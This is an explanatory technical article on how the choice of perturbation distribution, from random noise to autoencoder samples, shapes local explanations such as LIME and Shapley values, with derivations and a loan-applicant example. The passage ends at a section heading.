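# Random Noise and Autoencoder-Generated Samples in Local Explanations of Machine Learning Models

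## How local explanations probe a model with altered inputs

A local explanation describes why a machine learning model gave a particular output for one input. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. An applicant earns $38,000, owes $21,000, wants to borrow another $15,000 and has been in her current job for two years. The model estimates her probability of default at 0.70, and the bank turns her down. A local explanation shows how much each of those four facts contributed to the 0.70, and it need not hold for any other applicant.

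Many methods produce local explanations by altering the applicant's data, running the model on the altered versions and summarising how the predictions change. These methods are called "model-agnostic" because they don't require looking inside the model, so the same method works on a neural network or a thousand decision trees. The altered versions are drawn from a probability distribution, called the perturbation distribution, which affects the explanation. Random noise, applied to each feature (input variable) separately, takes the least computation. A generative model trained on real data, often an autoencoder, takes more, but its samples look more like actual applicants. Researchers disagree about whether the extra realism improves the explanation.

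Explanations are useful because a bad model can still have high accuracy. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. It had learned a quirk of the dataset, in which "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism class.

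### LIME step by step

That finding came from a method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025. LIME relies on the assumption that even a very complicated model behaves simply in a small enough region. It fits a simple model, called the local surrogate, in that region and presents it as the explanation. For the refused applicant, LIME works as follows.

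1. Choose the input to explain, which is her application.
2. Draw a large number of altered versions of it. The software's default for tables is 5,000.
3. Run the bank's model on every altered version and record the predicted probability of default.
4. Give each altered version a weight that falls with its distance from the real application.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded predictions, so that errors on heavily weighted versions cost more.
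6. Read the linear model's coefficients as the explanation. A positive coefficient on existing debt means that her debt pushed the prediction towards default.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\hat{g}_x = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \big[\,L_x(g) + \Omega(g)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the input and $\hat{g}_x$ is the explanation that comes out. $G$ is the family of permitted surrogates, such as all linear models, and $g$ is one member of it. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The term $L_x(g)$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$, the model under explanation, near $x$. For linear surrogates it is a weighted squared error over the $n$ altered inputs:

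$$L_x(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(f(z_i) - g(z_i')\big)^2, \qquad w_i = e^{-D(x,\,z_i)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Each altered input has two forms. The model receives $z_i$, while $z_i'$ is a simplified version, a string of ones and zeros that records which parts of the original remain. $D$ is a distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight $w_i$ decreases as that distance grows. In the original paper, $\Omega$ is infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients, which limits explanations to $K$ features. Solving this exactly is intractable, so the algorithm first selects $K$ features with Lasso, a regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

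Nothing in the formula fixes how to draw the altered inputs. That is left to the implementation, and it differs by type of data.

### Default noise, blanking and deletion

For a table of numbers, LIME by default sorts every numerical feature into quartiles. If the user switches this off, LIME draws values for each feature from a normal distribution centred on the feature's mean in the training data. The LIME package's documentation describes an option, `sample_around_instance`, that centres the distribution on the applicant's own figures instead, but it is off by default.

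In *lime tabular*, a public copy of the package's module for tables, the choice to centre the noise on the mean or the instance has no effect when the quartiles stay on, as they do by default. For each feature, the code picks a quartile at random, in proportion to the number of training rows in it, and then draws a number from that quartile. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes this last draw as coming from a normal distribution cut off at the quartile's edges, while *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes it as uniform. The noise therefore covers the whole range of the training data rather than centring on the applicant or the mean. The code draws each feature separately, without checking whether the debt is plausible for the income.

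The surrogate's inputs are ones and zeros that record how each altered applicant compares with the original applicant. A 1 for debt means that the altered applicant falls in the same debt quartile as the original. A coefficient of 0.12 on debt would mean that, other things equal, being in that quartile raises the predicted probability of default by 12 percentage points compared with being outside it. The surrogate cannot represent a smaller change, such as paying off $500 and staying in the same quartile.

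Some arithmetic on the defaults shows how far from local this is. Each quartile holds about a quarter of the training rows. With four features, about 1 altered applicant in 256 matches the real one on all of them, or roughly 20 out of 5,000, and nearly a third match her on none. *Explainability Fact Sheets* makes the same point in general terms, that the samples resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one, and adds that the weighting by closeness counterbalances it. At the default settings the counterbalance is weak. The kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and the weight in the code then works out as

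$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{1.125\,d}\right)$$

for an altered input that differs on $k$ of $d$ features. An altered applicant who shares none of the real applicant's quartiles still gets a weight of 0.41, against 1 for a perfect match. Christoph Molnar, in the textbook chapter *LIME*, calls sampling from the centre of the training data problematic but grants it one advantage. Distant samples are more likely to get different predictions from the model, and without some differences the surrogate has nothing to learn from.

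Images need another approach, because changing a single pixel rarely changes a prediction. LIME divides the picture into superpixels, connected patches of similar colour. Each altered image keeps a random selection of patches and replaces the rest with grey or an average colour. This limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so no pattern of missing patches will reveal it as the cue.

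LIME alters text by deleting words. Molnar gives the example of a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", to which a decision tree assigns a 0.99 probability of being spam. One altered version reads "Christmas Song visit my ;)". In the five variations Molnar lists, the probability stays at 0.99 when "channel!" is kept and drops to 0.17 when it is deleted. LIME therefore gives "channel!" a large positive weight and the other words shown a weight of zero. In a second comment, "PSY is a good guy", every word gets a weight of zero because no deletion changes the predicted class. These weights accurately reflect the experiment, but they don't show what made the comment look legitimate.

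### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the behaviour of the model it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, meaning agreement near the input, and point out that it does not imply agreement elsewhere. For example, a feature can matter a great deal across all applicants but hardly at all for the one being explained. The LIME package reports the $R^2$ of the surrogate as a measure of fidelity, which is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the linear fit reproduces. It computes this score on the same altered inputs it used to fit the surrogate. A high $R^2$ therefore shows only that the surrogate matches the model on those inputs, which may describe implausible applicants.

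Stability is how little an explanation changes when the method is run again on the same input. Since the altered inputs are random, a second run uses different ones and can produce different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weights. But Molnar reports getting different explanations on repeating the sampling, and Knab and colleagues list instability among the five main problems that later variants of LIME try to fix. Weighting reduces the influence of distant samples, but the nearby samples still differ between runs.

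Drawing more samples makes the explanations more stable. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that, as the number of samples grows, the coefficients of default tabular LIME approach values given by explicit formulas, which depend on the algorithm's parameters as well as on the model. A bank that ran enough queries could therefore get the same explanation every time, but the default settings would still shape it. An explanation can even be perfectly stable without reflecting the model at all, as it would be if a method returned "debt" for every applicant.

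### Shapley values and the problem of missing features

The other main family of methods borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko first applied it to model predictions in 2010, as *shapr* (2025) recounts, and it became popular after Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented their version, SHAP. The players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. For feature $i$ out of a set $N$ of $d$ features, the Shapley value is

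$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a group of features that does not include $i$, $|S|$ is the number of features in it, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when $i$ is added to $S$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, interpret the fraction in front as the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are put in a random order. The Shapley value is then the average contribution of $i$ over all possible orders.

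A simplified loan model that uses only income and debt might predict 0.20 with neither known, 0.35 with only income known, 0.40 with only debt known and 0.70 with both known. Adding income first raises the prediction by 0.15, and adding it second raises it by 0.30, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.225. Debt adds 0.20 or 0.35, so its value is 0.275. The two values sum to 0.50, exactly the difference between the applicant's prediction and the starting point. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to sum to this difference.

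Most models cannot make a prediction when income is known but debt is not, although the example assumed that the bank's model could. That model requires a number in the debt column, and entering zero would describe a borrower with no debt rather than one whose debt is unknown. One could train a separate model for every group of features, but four features already require 16 models and twenty require more than a million. Lundberg and Lee instead keep the one model and average its predictions over possible values of the missing features. This requires a rule for choosing those values. Marginal sampling draws them from the data without regard to the known features, while conditional sampling draws values that fit the known features. *shapr* notes that marginal sampling, which is much easier, remains widely used although it runs the model on implausible combinations of values. Sarpong and Commey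 judge that the definition of $v$ is often the most consequential modelling choice in the method.

LIME and SHAP are closer relatives than their formulas suggest. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's weighted regression returns Shapley values exactly if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces the distance-based weight with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features kept. With four features, an altered applicant who keeps one real feature gets the same weight, 0.25, as one who keeps three, whereas LIME favours the one who keeps three. So Shapley explanations give up on closeness altogether in this sense, and yet they depend just as much on what goes into the altered slots.

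### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a bottleneck. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the input to a short list of numbers, the code. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the input from the code. Training minimises the reconstruction error, for instance $\lVert x - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x)) \rVert^2$. The space of possible codes is the latent space. Copying through a bottleneck is feasible only because real data have structure: incomes, debts and loan requests tend to rise together, so two numbers might capture most of an application's four, perhaps one for the size of the applicant's finances and another for how stretched they are. A small step in the latent space then changes several features at once, in a combination that resembles real applicants. (The region where real data lie is called the data manifold.)

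During training, a denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input $\tilde{x}$ and must reconstruct the clean original $x$, so its loss is $\lVert x - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\tilde{x})) \rVert^2$. It learns to move unusual combinations of features back towards normal ones. However, it doesn't provide a way to generate new applicants, because the codes of real applicants may form scattered clusters, and a code picked at random from the gaps between them can decode to an unrealistic applicant.

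A variational autoencoder, or VAE, closes the gaps. Its encoder outputs a small probability distribution $q(c \mid x)$ over codes $c$, usually a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and the decoder works from a random draw. The loss has two terms:

$$\ell(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(c \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid c)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the decoder's distribution $p(x \mid c)$ makes the original input likely. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which penalises code distributions that differ from a standard normal distribution $p(c)$. The two terms conflict because accurate reconstruction favours distinct codes for different applicants, while the second term pushes all codes towards the same distribution. After successful training,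 decoding a code drawn from the standard normal distribution produces a plausible artificial applicant.

In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) also use a VAE to measure distance. Shifting an object slightly in a photograph changes many pixel values but is barely noticeable, so distance between pixels is a poor measure of similarity. They measure distance between codes instead. They also ran into a problem that affects any explanation using an autoencoder, because reconstruction is never exact. If the bank's model refuses the applicant but accepts her reconstruction, the experiment doesn't explain her refusal. Vlassopoulos and colleagues call agreement between the two decisions label stability, and they adjust the VAE's training to favour it.

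## Why the explanation depends on the perturbation distribution

LIME's last step is a regression. When the surrogate is linear, we can calculate the coefficients that the regression approaches as the number of altered inputs grows, and they depend on the distribution from which those inputs are drawn.

### The coefficients after many samples

Let $z$ be a random altered input with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Leaving out LIME's weights and complexity penalty for now, the fit chooses the surrogate $g(z) = \beta^\top z + b$ that minimises

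$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(z) - \beta^\top z - b)^2\big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(z)] - \beta^\top\mu$. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\Sigma\beta = \mathrm{cov}(z, f(z)), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(z, f(z)).$$

The covariance term has one entry per feature, which measures how strongly the prediction rises with that feature across the samples. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects for correlated features, so that a rise due to income is not attributed to debt. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues derived this formula in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) for a simplified LIME without quartiles or weights, using Gaussian noise centred on the input. The calculation also works for other distributions, as long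 as $\Sigma$ has an inverse.

If the model is linear, $f(z) = \theta^\top z$, the covariance term equals $\Sigma\theta$, so the regression returns $\theta$ whatever the distribution. If the model is nonlinear, the coefficients depend on the distribution. Suppose the prediction is the square of a single feature, whose value is 3 for the applicant and whose training mean is 1. The regression gives a coefficient of 6 when Gaussian noise is centred on the applicant and 2 when it is centred on the training mean.

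### Gaussian noise and averaged gradients

With Gaussian noise the formula has a simple reading. The gradient $\nabla f$ lists the slope of the model in each feature, and a result known as Stein's lemma shows that $\mathrm{cov}(z, f(z)) = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(z)]$. The two covariance matrices cancel, leaving

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(z)].$$

The surrogate's coefficients are the model's slopes, averaged over the noise cloud. For one feature the proof takes a line of calculus. A normal density $p$ with mean $x$ and variance $s^2$ satisfies $(z-x)\,p(z) = -s^2 p'(z)$, and integrating by parts then gives

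$$\mathrm{cov}(z,f(z)) = \int (z-x)f(z)p(z)\,dz = -s^2\!\int f(z)p'(z)\,dz = s^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(z)].$$

SmoothGrad, which needs access to the model's gradients, computes this average directly by adding noise to the input many times. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with their version of LIME on neural networks trained on simulated data and on data about company bankruptcies and online shopping. The two explanations were nearly identical after about 100 samples. The identity requires a model without jumps. A decision tree has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns zeros, while LIME's regression still detects the steps.

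The averaged slope depends on how widely the perturbations are spread. For example, the model $f(z) = z^3 - 3z$ has a slope of −3 at $z = 0$. Averaged over noise around that point with standard deviation $s$, the slope is $3s^2 - 3$, which equals −2.25 for $s = 0.5$, 0 for $s = 1$ and 9 for $s = 2$. The feature's estimated effect on the prediction can therefore be negative, zero or positive, depending on the noise.

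Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, give an example in which wide sampling credits features that the model isn't using. Their model switches between two formulas according to the sign of a sixth feature:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 & \text{if } x_6 < 0\\ a_3x_3 + a_4x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0\end{cases}$$

For an applicant with $x_6 = -1$, features 3 and 4 do not affect the prediction, but Amoukou and Brunel show that both LIME and Shapley values can still assign them importance. With Gaussian noise, the average-slope formula gives feature 3 an erroneous coefficient of $a_3$ times the share of samples in which feature 6 turns positive. That share is 16% for a standard deviation of 1 and 0.003% for a standard deviation of 0.25. A narrower sampler would therefore reduce the error, but a more realistic one wouldn't, because all the features in this example are independent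 and independent noise breaks no relation between them.

Narrow noise also has a drawback. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when the input moves by a small distance, the explanation changes by at most that distance times $G/(2s)$, where $G$ is the largest slope of the model. This guarantee weakens as the noise narrows, because the noisy samples around two nearby applicants then overlap less. In the experiments, however, explanations with narrower noise needed fewer samples to become robust, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that their worst-case analysis is too pessimistic.

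### No best explanation without a neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the point beyond LIME. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad and the regression form of SHAP, all approximate the model with a simpler one near the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood they sample and the error they minimise. They then prove, in what they call a no free lunch theorem, that however well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $\min_g \max_x \ell(f, g, x)$. This bound is the largest error, over the whole input space, of the best linear model $g$, where $\ell$ measures the error of $g$ against the model $f$ at the point $x$. The bound is zero, and so trivial, when $f$ is itself linear, but for any other model the best explanation is defined only for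 a given neighbourhood.

They also ran a test on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. Each method ranked the features, and the researchers altered the ones it ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction. The methods that did best were those that use the same kind of perturbation as the test. LIME and SHAP did best when the researchers set features to zero, and SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise.

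Differences in the perturbation distribution account for some of the disagreement that users see between explanation methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend stating the perturbation distribution with every published attribution, since the numbers have no meaning without it.

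### Two features that always agree

Perturbation distributions differ in how local they are and in whether their samples preserve the relations between features. A model with two features illustrates why the second property matters.

Suppose the bank stores monthly income twice, once from the application form ($x_1$) and once from payslips ($x_2$), and the two always agree. Its model is

$$f = 11x_1 - 10x_2.$$

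For every real applicant, $x_1 = x_2$, so $f = x_1$. The model behaves exactly as if it used one income column with a coefficient of 1.

With independent noise, the explanation is $(11, -10)$. If both features have variance $s^2$, their covariances with the output are $(11s^2, -10s^2)$, and dividing by $s^2$ recovers the model's coefficients exactly. But a loan officer would conclude that a higher income on the payslip counts heavily against the applicant, even though no real applicant's payslip income can rise while the income on her form stays the same. The large coefficients come from the second term when the model is written as $0.5(x_1+x_2) + 10.5(x_1-x_2)$. That term measures the disagreement between the columns, which accounts for 99.8% of the variance in the output under independent noise but is always zero in real data.

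Now draw samples that keep $x_1 = x_2$. The covariance matrix becomes

$$\Sigma = s^2\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has no inverse. The equation $\Sigma\beta = \mathrm{cov}(z, f(z))$ still holds, but both of its rows reduce to $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1$. The samples determine the sum of the coefficients and nothing else. $(11, -10)$ fits them perfectly, and so do $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-100, 101)$. Statisticians call this a loss of identifiability, and no number of samples cures it. Han and colleagues build the same condition into their framework, which guarantees recovery of a linear model only if the perturbations span the input space.

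Software still has to return one pair of coefficients, and a common rule picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, $(0.5, 0.5)$. Ridge regression, which LIME uses for its final fit by default, adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ and gives nearly the same result. Agarwal and colleagues give the formula for this case as $\beta = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(z, f(z))$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With identical columns, each coefficient is $s^2/(2s^2+\lambda)$, just under one half. The even split comes from the penalty and would be the same for a model that ignored payslips. Lasso, which penalises absolute values, doesn't determine a split, because $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and everything between them have the same penalty.

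Real features rarely agree perfectly, so the intermediate cases matter more in practice. The ridge formula gives these coefficients for the bank's model when the features have variance 1 and $\lambda = 0.01$:

| Correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the samples | Coefficient on $x_1$ | Coefficient on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.89 | −9.90 |
| 0.9 | 10.04 | −9.05 |
| 0.99 | 5.75 | −4.75 |
| 0.999 | 1.45 | −0.46 |
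| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model is the same in every row. Without the penalty, the first four rows would all be $(11, -10)$, but the estimates for a curved model would become very noisy. The variance of the estimated difference between the coefficients grows in proportion to $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. If the surrogate's errors are of similar size, a user needs 100 times as many samples at a correlation of 0.99 as at zero to estimate that difference equally well.

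So independent noise yields coefficients that describe the model's behaviour on applicants who never occur, while realistic samples cannot separate features that move together. Researchers disagree about which of these two answers an explanation should give. Autoencoders have the second problem by design, because a decoder that turns a two-number code into four features produces samples on a two-dimensional surface. Close to the applicant that surface is nearly flat, so the samples determine two combinations of the four coefficients and the penalty determines the rest.

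Samples that either keep each income column or set it to zero produce a third explanation. Han and colleagues show that the coefficients then equal the model's weights multiplied by the input. For an applicant with an income of 3 (in thousands of dollars) in both columns, the coefficients are $(33, -30)$.

### Weighting samples or drawing them closer

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show that LIME's weighting has the same effect as drawing unweighted samples from a narrower distribution. If $P$ is the original distribution, $w(z)$ the weight and $\ell(z)$ the surrogate's squared error at $z$, then

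$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w(z)\,\ell(z)\big] = Z\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[\ell(z)\big], \qquad \tilde P(z) = \frac{w(z)P(z)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_P[w(z)].$$

The constant $Z$ doesn't affect which surrogate fits best, so weights are one way of specifying a perturbation distribution. The formula for $\beta$ therefore also applies to weighted LIME, with means and covariances taken under $\tilde P$.

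For the bank's table of four features, the default weights have the same small effect as raising the chance of drawing a feature's value from the applicant's own quartile from 25% to 29%.

For images the weights do far too much. Tan and colleagues write the weight of a picture with $k$ patches removed as $e^{-k/\sigma^2}$, with a default kernel width $\sigma$ of 0.25. LIME removes each patch with probability one half. The equivalent narrower distribution keeps each patch independently with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. The change also divides the ridge penalty by $Z$, which can be tiny. For a picture with 20 patches, the formulas give:

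| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Chance that a patch stays | Patches removed on average | Penalty multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.000002 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 730,000 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.4 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 9.8 | 1.5 |

At small kernel widths, the penalty outweighs the data and pushes every coefficient towards zero. The remaining differences between coefficients are mostly sampling noise, and Tan and colleagues identify this as the main source of LIME's instability on images.

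Weighting and direct sampling converge to the same limit, but weighting needs more samples because most of the images it queries get very small weights. At a width of 1 with 20 patches, 1,000 weighted samples are equivalent to about 21 drawn directly, by the standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. Tan and colleagues also prove that a sufficient number of samples grows exponentially with the number of patches for LIME, but only as the fifth power of the number of patches for direct sampling. These are upper bounds on the samples needed, so they don't prove that LIME needs exponentially more.

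Tan and colleagues generated explanations for each of 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds. They measured the overlap between two runs' 20 top-ranked patches by dividing the number of patches in both by the number in either. At the default width, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, whereas direct sampling gave stable explanations with 200 to 400. The result at that width is somewhat suspect because the formula, taken literally, implies a 99.9% chance that 400 direct samples of a 20-patch picture remove no patches. Every sample would then be the original photograph, and the explanation would be stable because it contained no information. Direct sampling's advantage at larger widths is better evidence, because patches do disappear there.

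Tan and colleagues also describe a variant that adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of using grey patches. This brings the samples closer to the input, and the coefficients become averaged gradients. HF-LIME, the method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), likewise builds locality into the sampling. It picks a random direction and then a distance from a kernel-weighted distribution, so every sample falls within a fixed radius of the input.

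### What the kernel width does

The kernel width sets how far $\tilde P$ spreads. When the width is large, all samples count equally, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the coefficients for tabular data. If features are split into quartiles, the coefficient on debt is the average prediction over samples in the applicant's debt quartile minus the average over samples outside it. The other features range over the whole dataset in both averages.

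At very small widths, the ridge penalty dominates and the coefficients shrink to zero. Between very small and large widths, a coefficient can change sign, as one did when the researchers varied the width for a model trained on wine data. At one width, a user who trusted the explanation would conclude that the feature raises the prediction, and at another, that it lowers it. The researchers recommend large widths to avoid this range. Large widths make the explanation more stable but less local.

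Other settings can remove a feature from the explanation. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), which analyses a simplified version of LIME, finds that some widths can set the coefficient of an important feature to zero. The number of bins can have the same effect in the default version. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* describes a linear model with ten features, explained at a point near the middle of the data. Increasing the number of bins per feature from four to five moved all ten coefficients close to zero, because the samples above and below the central bin cancelled out.

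### Choosing informative samples

Recent methods pick samples for what they add to those already drawn. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, present one called EAGLE. Its surrogate is a Bayesian linear regression, which returns a range of plausible coefficients along with a best estimate. If the rows of a matrix $A$ are the altered inputs so far and $W$ is a diagonal matrix of their weights, the uncertainty about the coefficients is proportional to

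$$V = (A^\top W A + I)^{-1},$$

and a new candidate $z$ receives the score $w(z)\,z^\top V z$. The score is high for candidates that lie close to the input and in a direction that earlier samples have left uncertain. Chugh and colleagues prove that the candidate with the highest score has the largest expected information gain about the coefficients. In their experiments EAGLE starts with ten random samples, scores a pool of 1,000 candidates, queries the model on the best ten, updates $V$ and repeats until it has used 500 queries.

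For the two income columns, the more informative candidate is the less realistic one. After 50 samples of weight 1, in which the two columns are equal and have variance 1, the score is 0.02 for the realistic candidate $(1, 1)$ and 2 for the contradictory candidate $(1, -1)$. EAGLE will therefore start with applicants whose form and payslip disagree, if the pool contains any. If all the applicants in the pool are realistic, no selection rule can separate the two coefficients.

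Chugh and colleagues tested EAGLE on four tabular and two image datasets, measuring how much the top five features overlapped between runs. EAGLE was more stable than LIME on all six, scoring 0.78 against 0.65 on the German credit data, for instance. GLIME's direct sampling scored highest on ImageNet, at 0.92 against EAGLE's 0.83, but it scored below LIME on all four tabular datasets. EAGLE also needed 22% to 38% fewer queries to reduce uncertainty by the same amount as BayesLIME, an earlier method that picks samples by their uncertainty alone.

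These comparisons hold the number of queries fixed. On a dataset of criminal defendants, 500 queries took EAGLE 8.2 seconds and LIME 0.11. LIME could draw many more samples in the same time, so EAGLE is most useful when each query to the model is slow or expensive. $V$ depends on the samples and their weights but not on the model's predictions, so EAGLE's score doesn't direct queries to regions where the model curves. For a curved model, the selected samples also form a new perturbation distribution, which can change the coefficients as well as stabilize them.

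*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) explicitly changes what the explanation describes, to the nearest stretch of the boundary between approval and refusal. The method starts from points near the applicant and nudges each one until the model's decision flips, then nudges it back until the decision flips again. This produces pairs of points on either side of the boundary, and a logistic regression fitted to the pairs becomes the explanation. In tests on six datasets with three types of neural network, ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations, ahead of LIME and GLIME. For an applicant far from the boundary, the features that matter there may differ from those that change the prediction near her own data.

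## What it means for a sample to leave the data manifold

The bank's two income columns are always consistent, and real datasets contain many such relations, most of them less obvious. If we write these relations as constraints, we can test whether a sample has left the data manifold and calculate how often noise will move a sample off it.

### Constraints that real data satisfy

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, derive the constraints from the idea that a few hidden quantities produce the many features in a dataset. With $m$ hidden quantities and $d$ features,

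$$x_i = g_i(c_1, \dots, c_m;\ \epsilon_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, d,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is noise in feature $i$. When that noise is negligible, a real data point can vary in only $m$ independent directions, so its features must satisfy $d - m$ equations:

$$\Psi_k(x_1, \dots, x_d) = 0, \qquad k = 1, \dots, d - m.$$

The data manifold is the set of inputs that satisfy every constraint $\Psi_k(x) = 0$. For the two income columns, the hidden quantity is the applicant's true income and the only constraint is $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. If two hidden quantities determined the four features of the loan application, there would be two constraints. Real measurements are rarely exact, so each constraint needs a tolerance $\tau_k$. A sample is off-manifold if $|\Psi_k(x)| > \tau_k$ for at least one $k$.

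A manifold in the strict sense is also thin and smooth. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, illustrate both properties with photographs. Natural images take up so little of the space of possible images that choosing pixel values at random would almost never produce one. Yet slightly deforming a photograph usually gives another plausible photograph. They also cite studies of common image datasets, all of which estimate the number of hidden quantities to be orders of magnitude smaller than the number of pixels. A single smooth surface is still a simplification, because the number of hidden quantities may vary across the data, and the data may cluster around the surface instead of lying exactly on it.

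Tables with categories fit this geometry less well, because nothing lies between "divorced" and "widowed". In such tables, a constraint amounts to a list of permitted combinations. For example, a 1994 US census dataset often used to test income predictions records education both as a diploma and as a number of years. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) counts 16 valid pairs of diploma and years.

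### Off-manifold, rare, distant and unfamiliar samples

Critics of random noise often call its samples unrealistic, which can mean several things. A sample is off-manifold if it breaks a constraint that real data satisfy. It is low-density if it satisfies the constraints but few real cases resemble it. It is far from the explained input if their feature values differ a lot. It is outside the training distribution if the process that generated the training data would not produce it.

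The refused applicant earns about $3,200 a month. Suppose the bank has a few very rich customers and screens out anyone earning less than $3,000 a month before their application reaches the model. The table classifies four altered versions of her.

| Income on form / payslips | Off-manifold | Low-density | Far from the applicant | Outside the training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,200 / $3,300 | Yes | Not applicable | No | Disputed |
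| $8,000 / $8,000 | No | No | Yes | No |
| $60,000 / $60,000 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| $2,900 / $2,900 | No | Yes (zero) | No | Yes |

The disputed entry reflects a question in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* by D'Angelo and Henning (2021), which asks whether points off the manifold clearly count as out-of-distribution, given that a little noise is enough to move an image off it. The manifold's boundary is also a matter of convention. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) measures how far a code lies from the centre of the training codes in an autoencoder's latent space. It sets the boundary at the distance that encloses 95% of the training data, so one training example in twenty falls outside.

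Rare samples can be valid. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) treats sparsely populated regions as part of the manifold and steers an image generator towards them. An explanation method that rejected every rare sample would discard valid samples along with impossible ones.

A high density does not prove that a sample is realistic, either. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, trained generative models on pictures of clothing and found that the models assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, which such models never generate. Their explanation is that probability equals density times volume, so a very thin region can have a high density but contain almost no probability. They illustrate this with a mixture of two clusters in three dimensions. The main cluster has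 spread $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny spread $\varepsilon$ in the third. The stray cluster has spread $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two, and it produces a fraction $\delta$ of the samples. The density is higher at the centre of the stray cluster than at the centre of the main one whenever $\varepsilon$ is less than about $\sigma\delta$. With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, it is ten times higher, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the stray cluster. Filtering perturbed inputs by a generative model's density is therefore an unreliable way to keep them on the manifold.

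### A spliced digit and a never-married husband

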